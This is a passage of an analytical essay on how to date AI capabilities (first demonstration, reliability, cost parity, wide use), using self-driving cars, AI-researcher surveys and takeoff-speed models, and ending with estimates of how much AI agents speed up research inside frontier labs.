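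The rankings probably pushed many employees past that point, because they rewarded use whether or not it produced anything. Bain consultant Jue Wang told O'Brien that many users chose Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, including writing emails. A cheaper model could write those emails, so their high cost comes from a poor choice of model and doesn't show that AI can't compete on the task.

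龙 reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis spoke with more than 50 companies and blamed the extreme cases on bad incentives and loose management. SemiAnalysis found that most of the companies had set limits but that demand was still growing. It did some of its research at an AI conference, so it probably heard from companies unusually committed to AI.

Other evidence is less favourable. Axios reports that a Bain survey of 951 large companies found savings from AI well below what the companies had projected. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the company's AI use with more useful features for customers. AI may still have paid for itself, because savings below projections can exceed costs and benefits can exist even when they are hard to trace, but neither piece of evidence supports assuming that it did.

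Firms more likely set the limits because they had not measured what they were getting from AI than because it had failed the cost test. A firm that knew AI cost more than its engineers for a job would have reason to stop using it for that job. Many firms instead kept using AI and moved routine work to cheaper models. A broad limit can block valuable work along with wasteful work. 张 reports that the software company Databricks set no limit for its engineers.

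Some firms have begun to measure the results. In *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?*, DePillis describes Revenium, a service that links token spending to outcomes such as the number of software features a team releases. The cybersecurity company Elisity divides its AI bill by the average cost of an employee to get a number of virtual workers, then calculates revenue per worker, counting both humans and virtual workers. Elisity's measure could show whether revenue is keeping up with spending, but not which tasks AI does more cheaply than people.

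Hämäläinen's rule comes closer to the deployment threshold. If a person needs an hour to do a task and six minutes to check an agent's attempt, the agent can start to create value once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. This is the earlier break-even success rate, (*c* + *k*)/*H*, without the agent's fee. The fee can matter, because Hämäläinen also said that an agent's most expensive run at a task may cost up to 30 times as much as its cheapest. If the fee averaged a fifth of the human cost, the agent would have to succeed 30% of the time to break even.

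Providers could make the comparison easier by charging for results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, as Roytburg reports. The provider would then bear the cost of failed attempts, and a buyer could compare the price plus the cost of checking with a wage.

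## Dating a capability: first demonstration or competitive cost

OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and about a year later other models matched that score for less than a person would cost. A forecaster could give either date for when AI "could" solve the puzzles. A year's difference may not matter much, but for self-driving cars the two dates can be decades apart.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes progress in effectiveness, the ability to do tasks that no system could do before, from progress in efficiency, the ability to get the same result with fewer resources. A first demonstration marks progress in effectiveness, while cost parity usually requires progress in efficiency as well.

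### Four dates for one task

The date of a capability means little until someone specifies the task, the standard and the conditions. "AI can drive" specifies none of these. A better version is "A car with nobody at the wheel can take a passenger between any two addresses in central Phoenix, in ordinary weather, with no more serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers."

It helps to settle the wording before the results arrive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI partly on whether anyone could run the test and on how the definition may be revised. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which ranks systems from emerging to superhuman, gets partial marks on both because it describes what future benchmarks should require without supplying them, and has no fixed procedure for changing the levels.

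With the wording fixed, a forecaster can record four dates.

| Date | What must be true | Evidence | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | One success at the stated standard, under the stated conditions | A full record of the run, the number of attempts and any human help | An outside tester, or a rival who repeats the result |
| Reliable performance | The success rate stays above a stated level on new cases | Every run, including failures | An independent tester, safety regulator or insurer |
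| Cost parity | An acceptable result costs no more than it would from the best alternative | An itemised cost per successful task, the local wage and any subsidy | An auditor, or a customer who tries both |
| Wide use | The system does a stated share of the paid work | Counts of paid jobs and the size of the market | A regulator or statistics office |

Showing that a system is reliable takes far more evidence than showing that it can do a task once. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *q*, its chance of succeeding in all *n* trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000.

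AI can become reliable enough to use years after it first completes a task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at thousands of text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. AI had therefore done many of these tasks by 2024, but a firm that needs 95% success may have to wait until about 2030. Work had to be only "minimally sufficient" to count as a success, so a firm that needs good work would have to wait longer.

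The four dates can come in a different order. The invoice software described earlier failed half the time but was still cheaper than the clerk, because a person checked every entry. A subsidised service can also be widely used before it reaches cost parity.

### Self-driving, from 1995 to 2026

In 1995 a Mercedes that Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had fitted with cameras and computers drove about 1,000 miles to Denmark and back, at times faster than 100 miles an hour. A person took over about every six miles on average. The same year, Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab 5 steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes throughout and steered for the other 50 miles or so.

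DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held races for driverless cars. In the 2004 desert race, no car got further than about seven miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won. Six finished the 2007 race, which took place among other traffic on a closed air base. These results are unusually good evidence because DARPA set the rules in advance and judged the races itself. But the courses were closed, and the cars carried no passengers.

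Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. By late 2010 its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional human control, but only about 1,000 miles with none. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car without a steering wheel. The project, by then called Waymo, began running cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017. It launched a paid service there in 2018, at first mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020.

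Waymo's public driverless service covered 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas that same week. The service still has boundaries within each city. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), so driverless service can reach two neighbourhoods of Los Angeles on different dates.

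The date when AI could first drive depends on what counts as driving. It is 1995 if a person may supervise the car on a motorway, 2005 if an empty desert course is enough, 2015 if one trip on a route the company chose is enough, and 2020 if the public must be able to hail the car in part of one metropolitan area. AI still can't drive everywhere a licensed person can.

The task is the same throughout the next table. A car with nobody at the wheel must take a member of the public between two addresses they choose in a mapped part of an American city.

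| Date | Best answer | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Between 2017 and 2020 | Outsiders can't easily date the first private ride that met the standard |
| Reliable performance | By early 2026, judged by serious injuries | The comparison uses Waymo's own analysis, and deaths need more miles |
| Cost parity | Not established | Whether to count research and expansion, and what the real running costs are |
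| Wide use | 2026 in a few cities, not yet nationally | What share of rides counts as wide |

Waymo had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, and El Español reports that its advantage has held as the fleet has grown. A standard based on deaths requires more miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of 3/*n*, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in 15 months, while ten test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 500 years.

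A robotaxi may already cost less to run than a taxi with a driver. Waymo's service probably isn't cheaper once research and expansion are included, so two analysts who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether it has reached cost parity.

Wide use is easiest to check in California, where Hubbard took September's count of 1,528,823 driverless rides from the regulator's records. Elsewhere, outsiders have to estimate because Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. Waymo's share also depends on what it is measured against. Its 200 million miles a year may be a noticeable part of the taxi trade in San Francisco, but Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, of which Waymo accounts for roughly one in 16,000.

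For the self-driving task in the table, the lag between demonstration and deployment is six to nine years so far. People sometimes count from 1995 and get 30 years, but the 1995 cars did an easier task with a person's help. Most of the earlier delay occurred because the cars were not yet capable enough.

### What the surveys ask

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask for something close to a cost-parity date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of them, explains that society would change profoundly if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than humans.

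The latest published results come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of a 2024 round as still to come. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

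A separate question asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast probability reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Both questions require machines to be cheaper, so the cost requirement can't explain the 69-year gap between their 50% dates. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that respondents react differently to "tasks" and "occupations".

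Even for HLMI, forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. Researchers who gave a year for each probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning such answers into a single curve also requires judgement about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and then how to combine the curves.

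Readers can also mistake a forecast of feasibility for a forecast of adoption. Respondents to the question about full automation were asked to consider only feasibility, so 2116 is a forecast of when machines will reach cost parity in every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues left cost out of their definition of feasibility for 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry. They counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. That date can come before a first demonstration, because no lab has to have tried. The survey's dates for folding laundry and for replacing truck drivers therefore follow different conventions.

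Other forecasts and definitions treat cost differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", regardless of price. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, defines HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

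The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a cost limit in its definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available, outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and have an "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

| Forecast | What AI must do | Limit on cost | 50% date |
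|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Below human cost | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Every occupation | Below human cost | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most non-physical work | Five times human cost | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | None | 2040–2050 |
| AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task | None | 2030 |

The 2050 date is the median answer from experts asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance that it would. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

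The table can't show how much the cost clause matters, because the forecasts also differ in the people asked, the year and the work covered. A fairer test would split one panel at random and ask one half the question with the clause and the other half the same question without it.

The faster prices fall, the less the choice of cost limit changes a capability's date. If the cost of digital work falls fivefold a year, allowing AI to cost five times as much as a human, instead of requiring parity, makes the date one year earlier. For a robot that gets 10% cheaper each year, it makes the date 15 years earlier. The five-times limit is also loose because it counts only inference and leaves out checking and repair, which made up nearly all of GPT-5's cost in GDPval.

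Public surveys often leave out cost too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A single discovery would prove them right even if it cost a billion dollars.

### Where demonstration dates go wrong

A demonstration may be the best of many attempts. A system that succeeds once in 20 tries on average has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50, and its developer can publish only a success. People may also have helped the system, as researchers did by working Navlab 5's pedals. Both problems make the capability's date too early for the task as a buyer would understand it, so the record should include every attempt and all human help.

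Even an honest demonstration comes before most of a capability's economic effects. In Los Angeles, Uber and Lyft drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise that Tidmarsh (2026) describes in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. Other changes in the city may have contributed, but no such decline followed Stanley's win in the desert. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues more generally that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

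The case for using demonstration dates is that they are simple and give the longest warning. They don't depend on wages, exchange rates or a provider's pricing, so they are the same in Germany and India. When costs fall as fast as they have for ARC puzzles, a demonstration is a fair sign that parity is close. If the developer also publishes the cost, anyone can estimate the time until parity with the formula for cost trends.

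### Where parity dates go wrong

Cost parity is the better guide to when firms will replace workers, because firms compare the cost of the AI with the cost of the worker. But it gives too late a date when the buyer values the result at far more than a worker's wage. Suppose an intelligence agency would pay $1 million to break into a network. A specialist would charge $10,000, but none is available. If an AI can do it for $1 million and its cost falls tenfold a year, the agency can use it now, two years before it reaches parity with the specialist. The same can be true of research, as with the $100,000 attack on HAWK.

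*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking specific dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. It points out that AI could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive. One reader of *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)*, a post about the researcher survey, objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed either milestone.

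Requiring parity on "every task" delays the date further, because the date then depends on the hardest task. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar". If AI became cheaper than people at 95% of tasks in 2030 and at the last of the rest in 2060, the date would be 2060, long after most of the economic change.

Subsidised prices cause the opposite error. If a provider charges a third of what its service costs, the service will appear to reach cost parity too early. The error is only about eight months for digital work whose cost falls fivefold a year, but about ten years for the robot that gets 10% cheaper each year. A forecaster should therefore record both the price and the estimated cost.

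### Matching the date to the effect

The date should match the effect being forecast. For threats and scientific breakthroughs, that is usually the date of the first demonstration, including assisted runs, because attackers and researchers can use assistance too. The forecaster then has to ask who could afford the capability. A rule about letting machines work unsupervised should wait until they perform reliably. Whether firms replace staff depends on when AI costs no more than workers at the local wage, and changes in national wages or output depend on wide use.

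An ability may need more than one date. Suppose an AI system learns to find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. A government worried about sabotage should date the ability from the first success, even if it cost $1 million and took an expert's help. A company that employs people to look for such flaws should date it from when the system can find them reliably for less than those employees cost.

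## Carrying the dates into takeoff estimates

An estimate of takeoff speed gives the time between two levels of AI, such as systems that can do a fifth of office work and systems that can do all of it. Each level can be dated by its first demonstration, by cost parity or by wide use, and the choice can change the estimate a great deal. For example, two levels that laboratories demonstrate four years apart may come into wide use only one year apart, or as many as nine years apart.

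### The interval between two levels

Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the years in which developers first demonstrate a lower and a higher level of AI, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the deployment lags. Each level comes into wide use at *D* + *L*, so the time between them in use is

(*D*₂ + *L*₂) − (*D*₁ + *L*₁) = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

The time between two capability levels coming into use equals the time between their demonstrations, plus the later level's lag from demonstration to use, minus the earlier level's lag. This follows from the definition of a lag, whatever causes it. A long lag doesn't change takeoff speed by itself. If both levels took ten years to spread, levels demonstrated four years apart would still come into use four years apart.

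Suppose developers demonstrate the lower level in 2030, and it takes six years to spread because it is expensive and firms have to reorganise around it. They demonstrate the higher level in 2034, and it takes only three years because it starts out cheaper and firms have already reorganised. The two levels come into wide use in 2036 and 2037. Technical progress is steady, but employment and output would change little for years and then go through two large changes within twelve months.

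If the lag between capability and use is longer for the higher level than for the lower one, takeoff looks slower in the economy than in the laboratory. Suppose AI reaches the lower level in 2030 and the higher level in 2034. With lags of one year and six years, the dates of use are 2031 and 2040, so the gap between the levels grows from four years to nine. This could happen if the lower level covers work on a computer and the higher one also needs robots, which people have to build and install one at a time.

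The formula can even put the higher level before the lower one. A lag of six years for the lower level and one year for the higher would give dates of 2036 and 2035. But a system at the higher level can presumably do the lower level's work too, so firms would skip the older system and both levels would arrive in 2035.

The part of the lag due to cost depends on how expensive each level is when it first appears. If *R* is the cost ratio at the first demonstration and costs fall by a factor of *f* each year, the time between the two dates of cost parity is

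(*D*₂ − *D*₁) + ln(*R*₂ / *R*₁) / ln *f*

If both levels start at the same cost ratio, cost has no effect on the interval between them, however high that ratio is. If the lower level starts at 1,000 times the human cost and the higher level at 10 times, and costs fall tenfold a year, levels demonstrated four years apart reach parity with human cost two years apart. The interval grows if newer abilities start out more expensive. If the starting cost triples each year while costs fall fivefold, as in the earlier example of record-holding models, levels demonstrated four years apart would reach parity 6.7 years apart.

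Christiano's definition of takeoff uses world output, so it depends on when AI is used. Other measures, such as Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, ignore cost. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which gain some of their ability by using more computation for each answer. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come with higher costs, in which case that part would reach the economy later than the index implies.

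### How takeoff models treat cost

In a 2020 draft report known as "bio anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system. The condition was

computation needed for training / computation per dollar ≤ the most anyone would spend on one training run

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so at some date training transformative software becomes affordable. Cotra called software transformative if it would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, assuming people used it everywhere it was profitable. High running costs would reduce the number of profitable uses, but the affordability condition covers only the cost of training.

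This simplification works better for late dates than for early ones. Cotra's central assumptions were roughly that a human-level system needs 10^16 calculations per second, and that a dollar bought 10^17 calculations in 2020, with the price halving every two and a half years. An hour of work would then have cost $360 in 2020. It would cost about $22 in 2030 and 9 cents in 2050, a year close to Cotra's median date. If training became affordable by 2030, running the system for an hour would still cost close to an ordinary hourly wage, so a forecaster could not leave that cost out.

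Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. Its central estimate was about three years. In this model, AI can take over a task only once developers have trained a system well enough to do it and there is enough computing to run that system in place of people. More computing at the time of use can partly make up for less training.

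A task is therefore automated only once training is good enough and there is enough computing to run the system at scale. Suppose training is good enough for an easy task in 2030 and a hard one in 2034, but the computing to run either system at scale arrives only in 2035. Both tasks switch to AI in 2035. The shortage delays the easy task by five years and the hard task by one year, which makes takeoff more sudden. If the hard task needed so much computing that it had to wait until 2040, the shortage would instead make takeoff slower.

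Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model places automation inside a model of the whole economy. A task becomes automatable once training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, passes that task's threshold. The output of automated tasks then depends on how much compute is available to run AI and how much each task needs. The economy divides its income between consumption and investment, including investment in more compute.

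In GATE, a given stock of chips replaces fewer workers when running costs are high, so AI may be able to do many tasks before output rises much. Output then catches up as investors pay for more chips.

### If the first human-level systems cost more than people

Before reasoning models, forecasters often assumed that a laboratory able to train a human-level system could immediately run many copies of it, because training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, while running takes about two. In the time it took to train a model, the same chips could therefore process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

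Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could produce up to 45 trillion tokens, or 5.2 million a second. If each copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second, that is enough for 52,000 copies. Chips are less efficient at writing text than at training, so the actual number of copies would be lower.

Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this might no longer happen if developers reach human level by using much more computing power each time a model runs. If each copy needed 100 times as much, the laboratory above could run only 520 copies. The first human-level systems might also cost more than the people they could replace. Few employers would then switch to them at first, and society would have some time between seeing such a system and feeling its full effects.

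How long that would last depends on how quickly the cost falls. If the cost falls fivefold a year, a system that starts at ten times the human cost reaches parity in about 17 months, and one that starts at 100 times takes just under three years. For digital work, Ord's argument probably implies a delay of a few years at most, unless the cost of dependable work falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

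Buyers may also get more value from better systems. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote that growth in inference would limit both companies' ability to serve a model and customers' ability to afford it. A commenter asked about OpenAI's argument that the value of models was rising exponentially along with their cost. The commenter found it implausible that a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task, which would mean that the longer task could justify at most twice the cost. A system that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can finish half of it. This is a fair objection to using the wage as the limit, though it doesn't show how much buyers would pay.

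Another reason for AI laboratories to pay more than the wage is that they can train new models on the results. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of extra computing depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or to train better models. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 each for 100,000 worked solutions and trains a cheaper model on them. The $10 million is a fixed cost, which adds only one cent per task if the new model does a billion tasks. Even if no customer would pay $100 for a solution, the expensive system would still make the cheaper one arrive sooner.

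### AI research as a test

AI research affects takeoff differently from other work because speeding it up shortens the time until the next level is demonstrated. In the example with levels demonstrated in 2030 and 2034, suppose laboratories start using the lower level in 2031 and it doubles the speed of their research. The remaining three years of work then take a year and a half, so the higher level is demonstrated in mid-2032. This calculation doesn't depend on whether a bank or a hospital can afford the lower level yet.

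Laboratories have adopted their own agents quickly. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without anyone intervening, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers had changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from a better choice of tasks.

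The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices developers pay. The figure was just over $600 in mid-August, according to an earlier OpenAI post. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than developers do to run its own models, but it could sell the same computing to customers or use it for experiments, so the developer price may be close to the value of what it gives up.

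A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a rough idea of whether the agents are worth this much. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months with the best agents. That implies six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. If each of the six uses $2,400 a day, the team spends $14,400 a day to replace four people, or $3,600 a day for each person replaced. The team would break even if a researcher costs about $900,000 a year. A leading laboratory might pay that, counting shares, but a university would not, so the agents could be a bargain for the laboratory and far too expensive for the university. The answers were hypothetical, and the respondents did not have to pay for the agents.

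Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and found none of the work it measured to be fully autonomous. Claude studied how the work was done and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so the 26% is partly Claude's assessment of Claude.

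If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. This follows from *Amdahl's law*, which gives the speed-up of a process when only part of it gets faster. The speed-up could be larger because AI also helped with most of the remaining work, since over 90% of all the work was at least a collaboration between AI and people. It could be smaller because people had to spend time supervising the AI-led part. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

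In an outside estimate of the overall effect, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An acceleration seems likely, but its size and cause are much less certain.

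By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The pace may have changed in a month or so, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and Kavukcuoglu gave no measured speed-up.

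The laboratories' figures are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI counted completed tasks, Anthropic measured the share of work that AI led, and Google looked at the overall pace of research. Agents could finish many more tasks without speeding up research much if researchers still had to wait for experiments to run.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. It says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, and it interprets Anthropic's own estimate as something like 40 times. If progress is proportional to labour speed raised to a power *a*, then *a* is 0.43 under the fivefold estimate and 0.19 under the 40-fold one.

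| Labour speed needed to double progress | Implied *a* | Progress if labour is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with the bottom row unless Anthropic's researchers have sped up enormously. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

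### Why the number of copies may matter more than the price

A firm can decide whether to use an agent based on its price. A takeoff forecast also requires the number of agents that can run at once, which is the computing available for them divided by the computing each one needs. If that number is small, agents can be cheaper than people and still do little of the world's work, because buyers would compete for the computing and its price would rise until many of them gave up.

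Automating AI research would take far fewer agents than automating office work. OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, the equivalent of 1.9 agents running around the clock. At that rate, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would need about 3,800 agents running at any time. Replacing 100 million office workers with agents that each worked eight hours a day would take an average of 33 million, nearly 9,000 times as many. There could be enough computing to automate much of AI research years before there is enough to automate office work, even if an hour of agent time costs the same for both. An economy-wide date for cost parity could therefore come too late to serve as a warning of faster research.

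Laboratories can't expand their use of agents at the recent rate for long. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Epoch AI estimated a 4.6-fold increase in the world's capacity to run agents over a year. A laboratory can outpace that for a while by diverting computing power from other uses, but eventually it has to find more chips or run each agent with less computing power.

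It also has to leave enough computing for experiments. An agent may propose ten improvements to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them could occupy thousands of chips for a week. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing assigned to that class of models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so little of it stood idle. With computing this scarce, a laboratory has to consider the value of other uses for the chips, which may exceed the researcher's wage.

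### What to report with a forecast

Forecasters should give a capability date, a cost-parity date and an assumed deployment lag for each level. The table does this for the example with demonstrations in 2030 and 2034. The cost-parity dates are additional assumptions.

| | Lower level | Higher level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| Cost parity | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |
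| Wide use | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Deployment lag | 6 years | 3 years | −3 years |

The jump occurs because the lag shrinks by three years, two because of cost and one because of faster adoption after parity. A reader who expects chips to stay scarce can move the parity dates without disputing the technical forecast. For AI research, the forecaster should also give the date when laboratories start using the system and how many copies they can run, since both can affect when the next level appears.

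The lags are usually guesses, but an error in one need not carry over to the interval. Suppose each lag has a standard error of two years. If the errors are independent, the interval has a standard error of 2.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same regulations or the same shortage of chips would delay both levels, the interval's standard error falls to about 1.3 years. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about how long adoption takes and still get the takeoff speed roughly right. The change in the lag needs the most justification, because without it the levels in the table would arrive four years apart.
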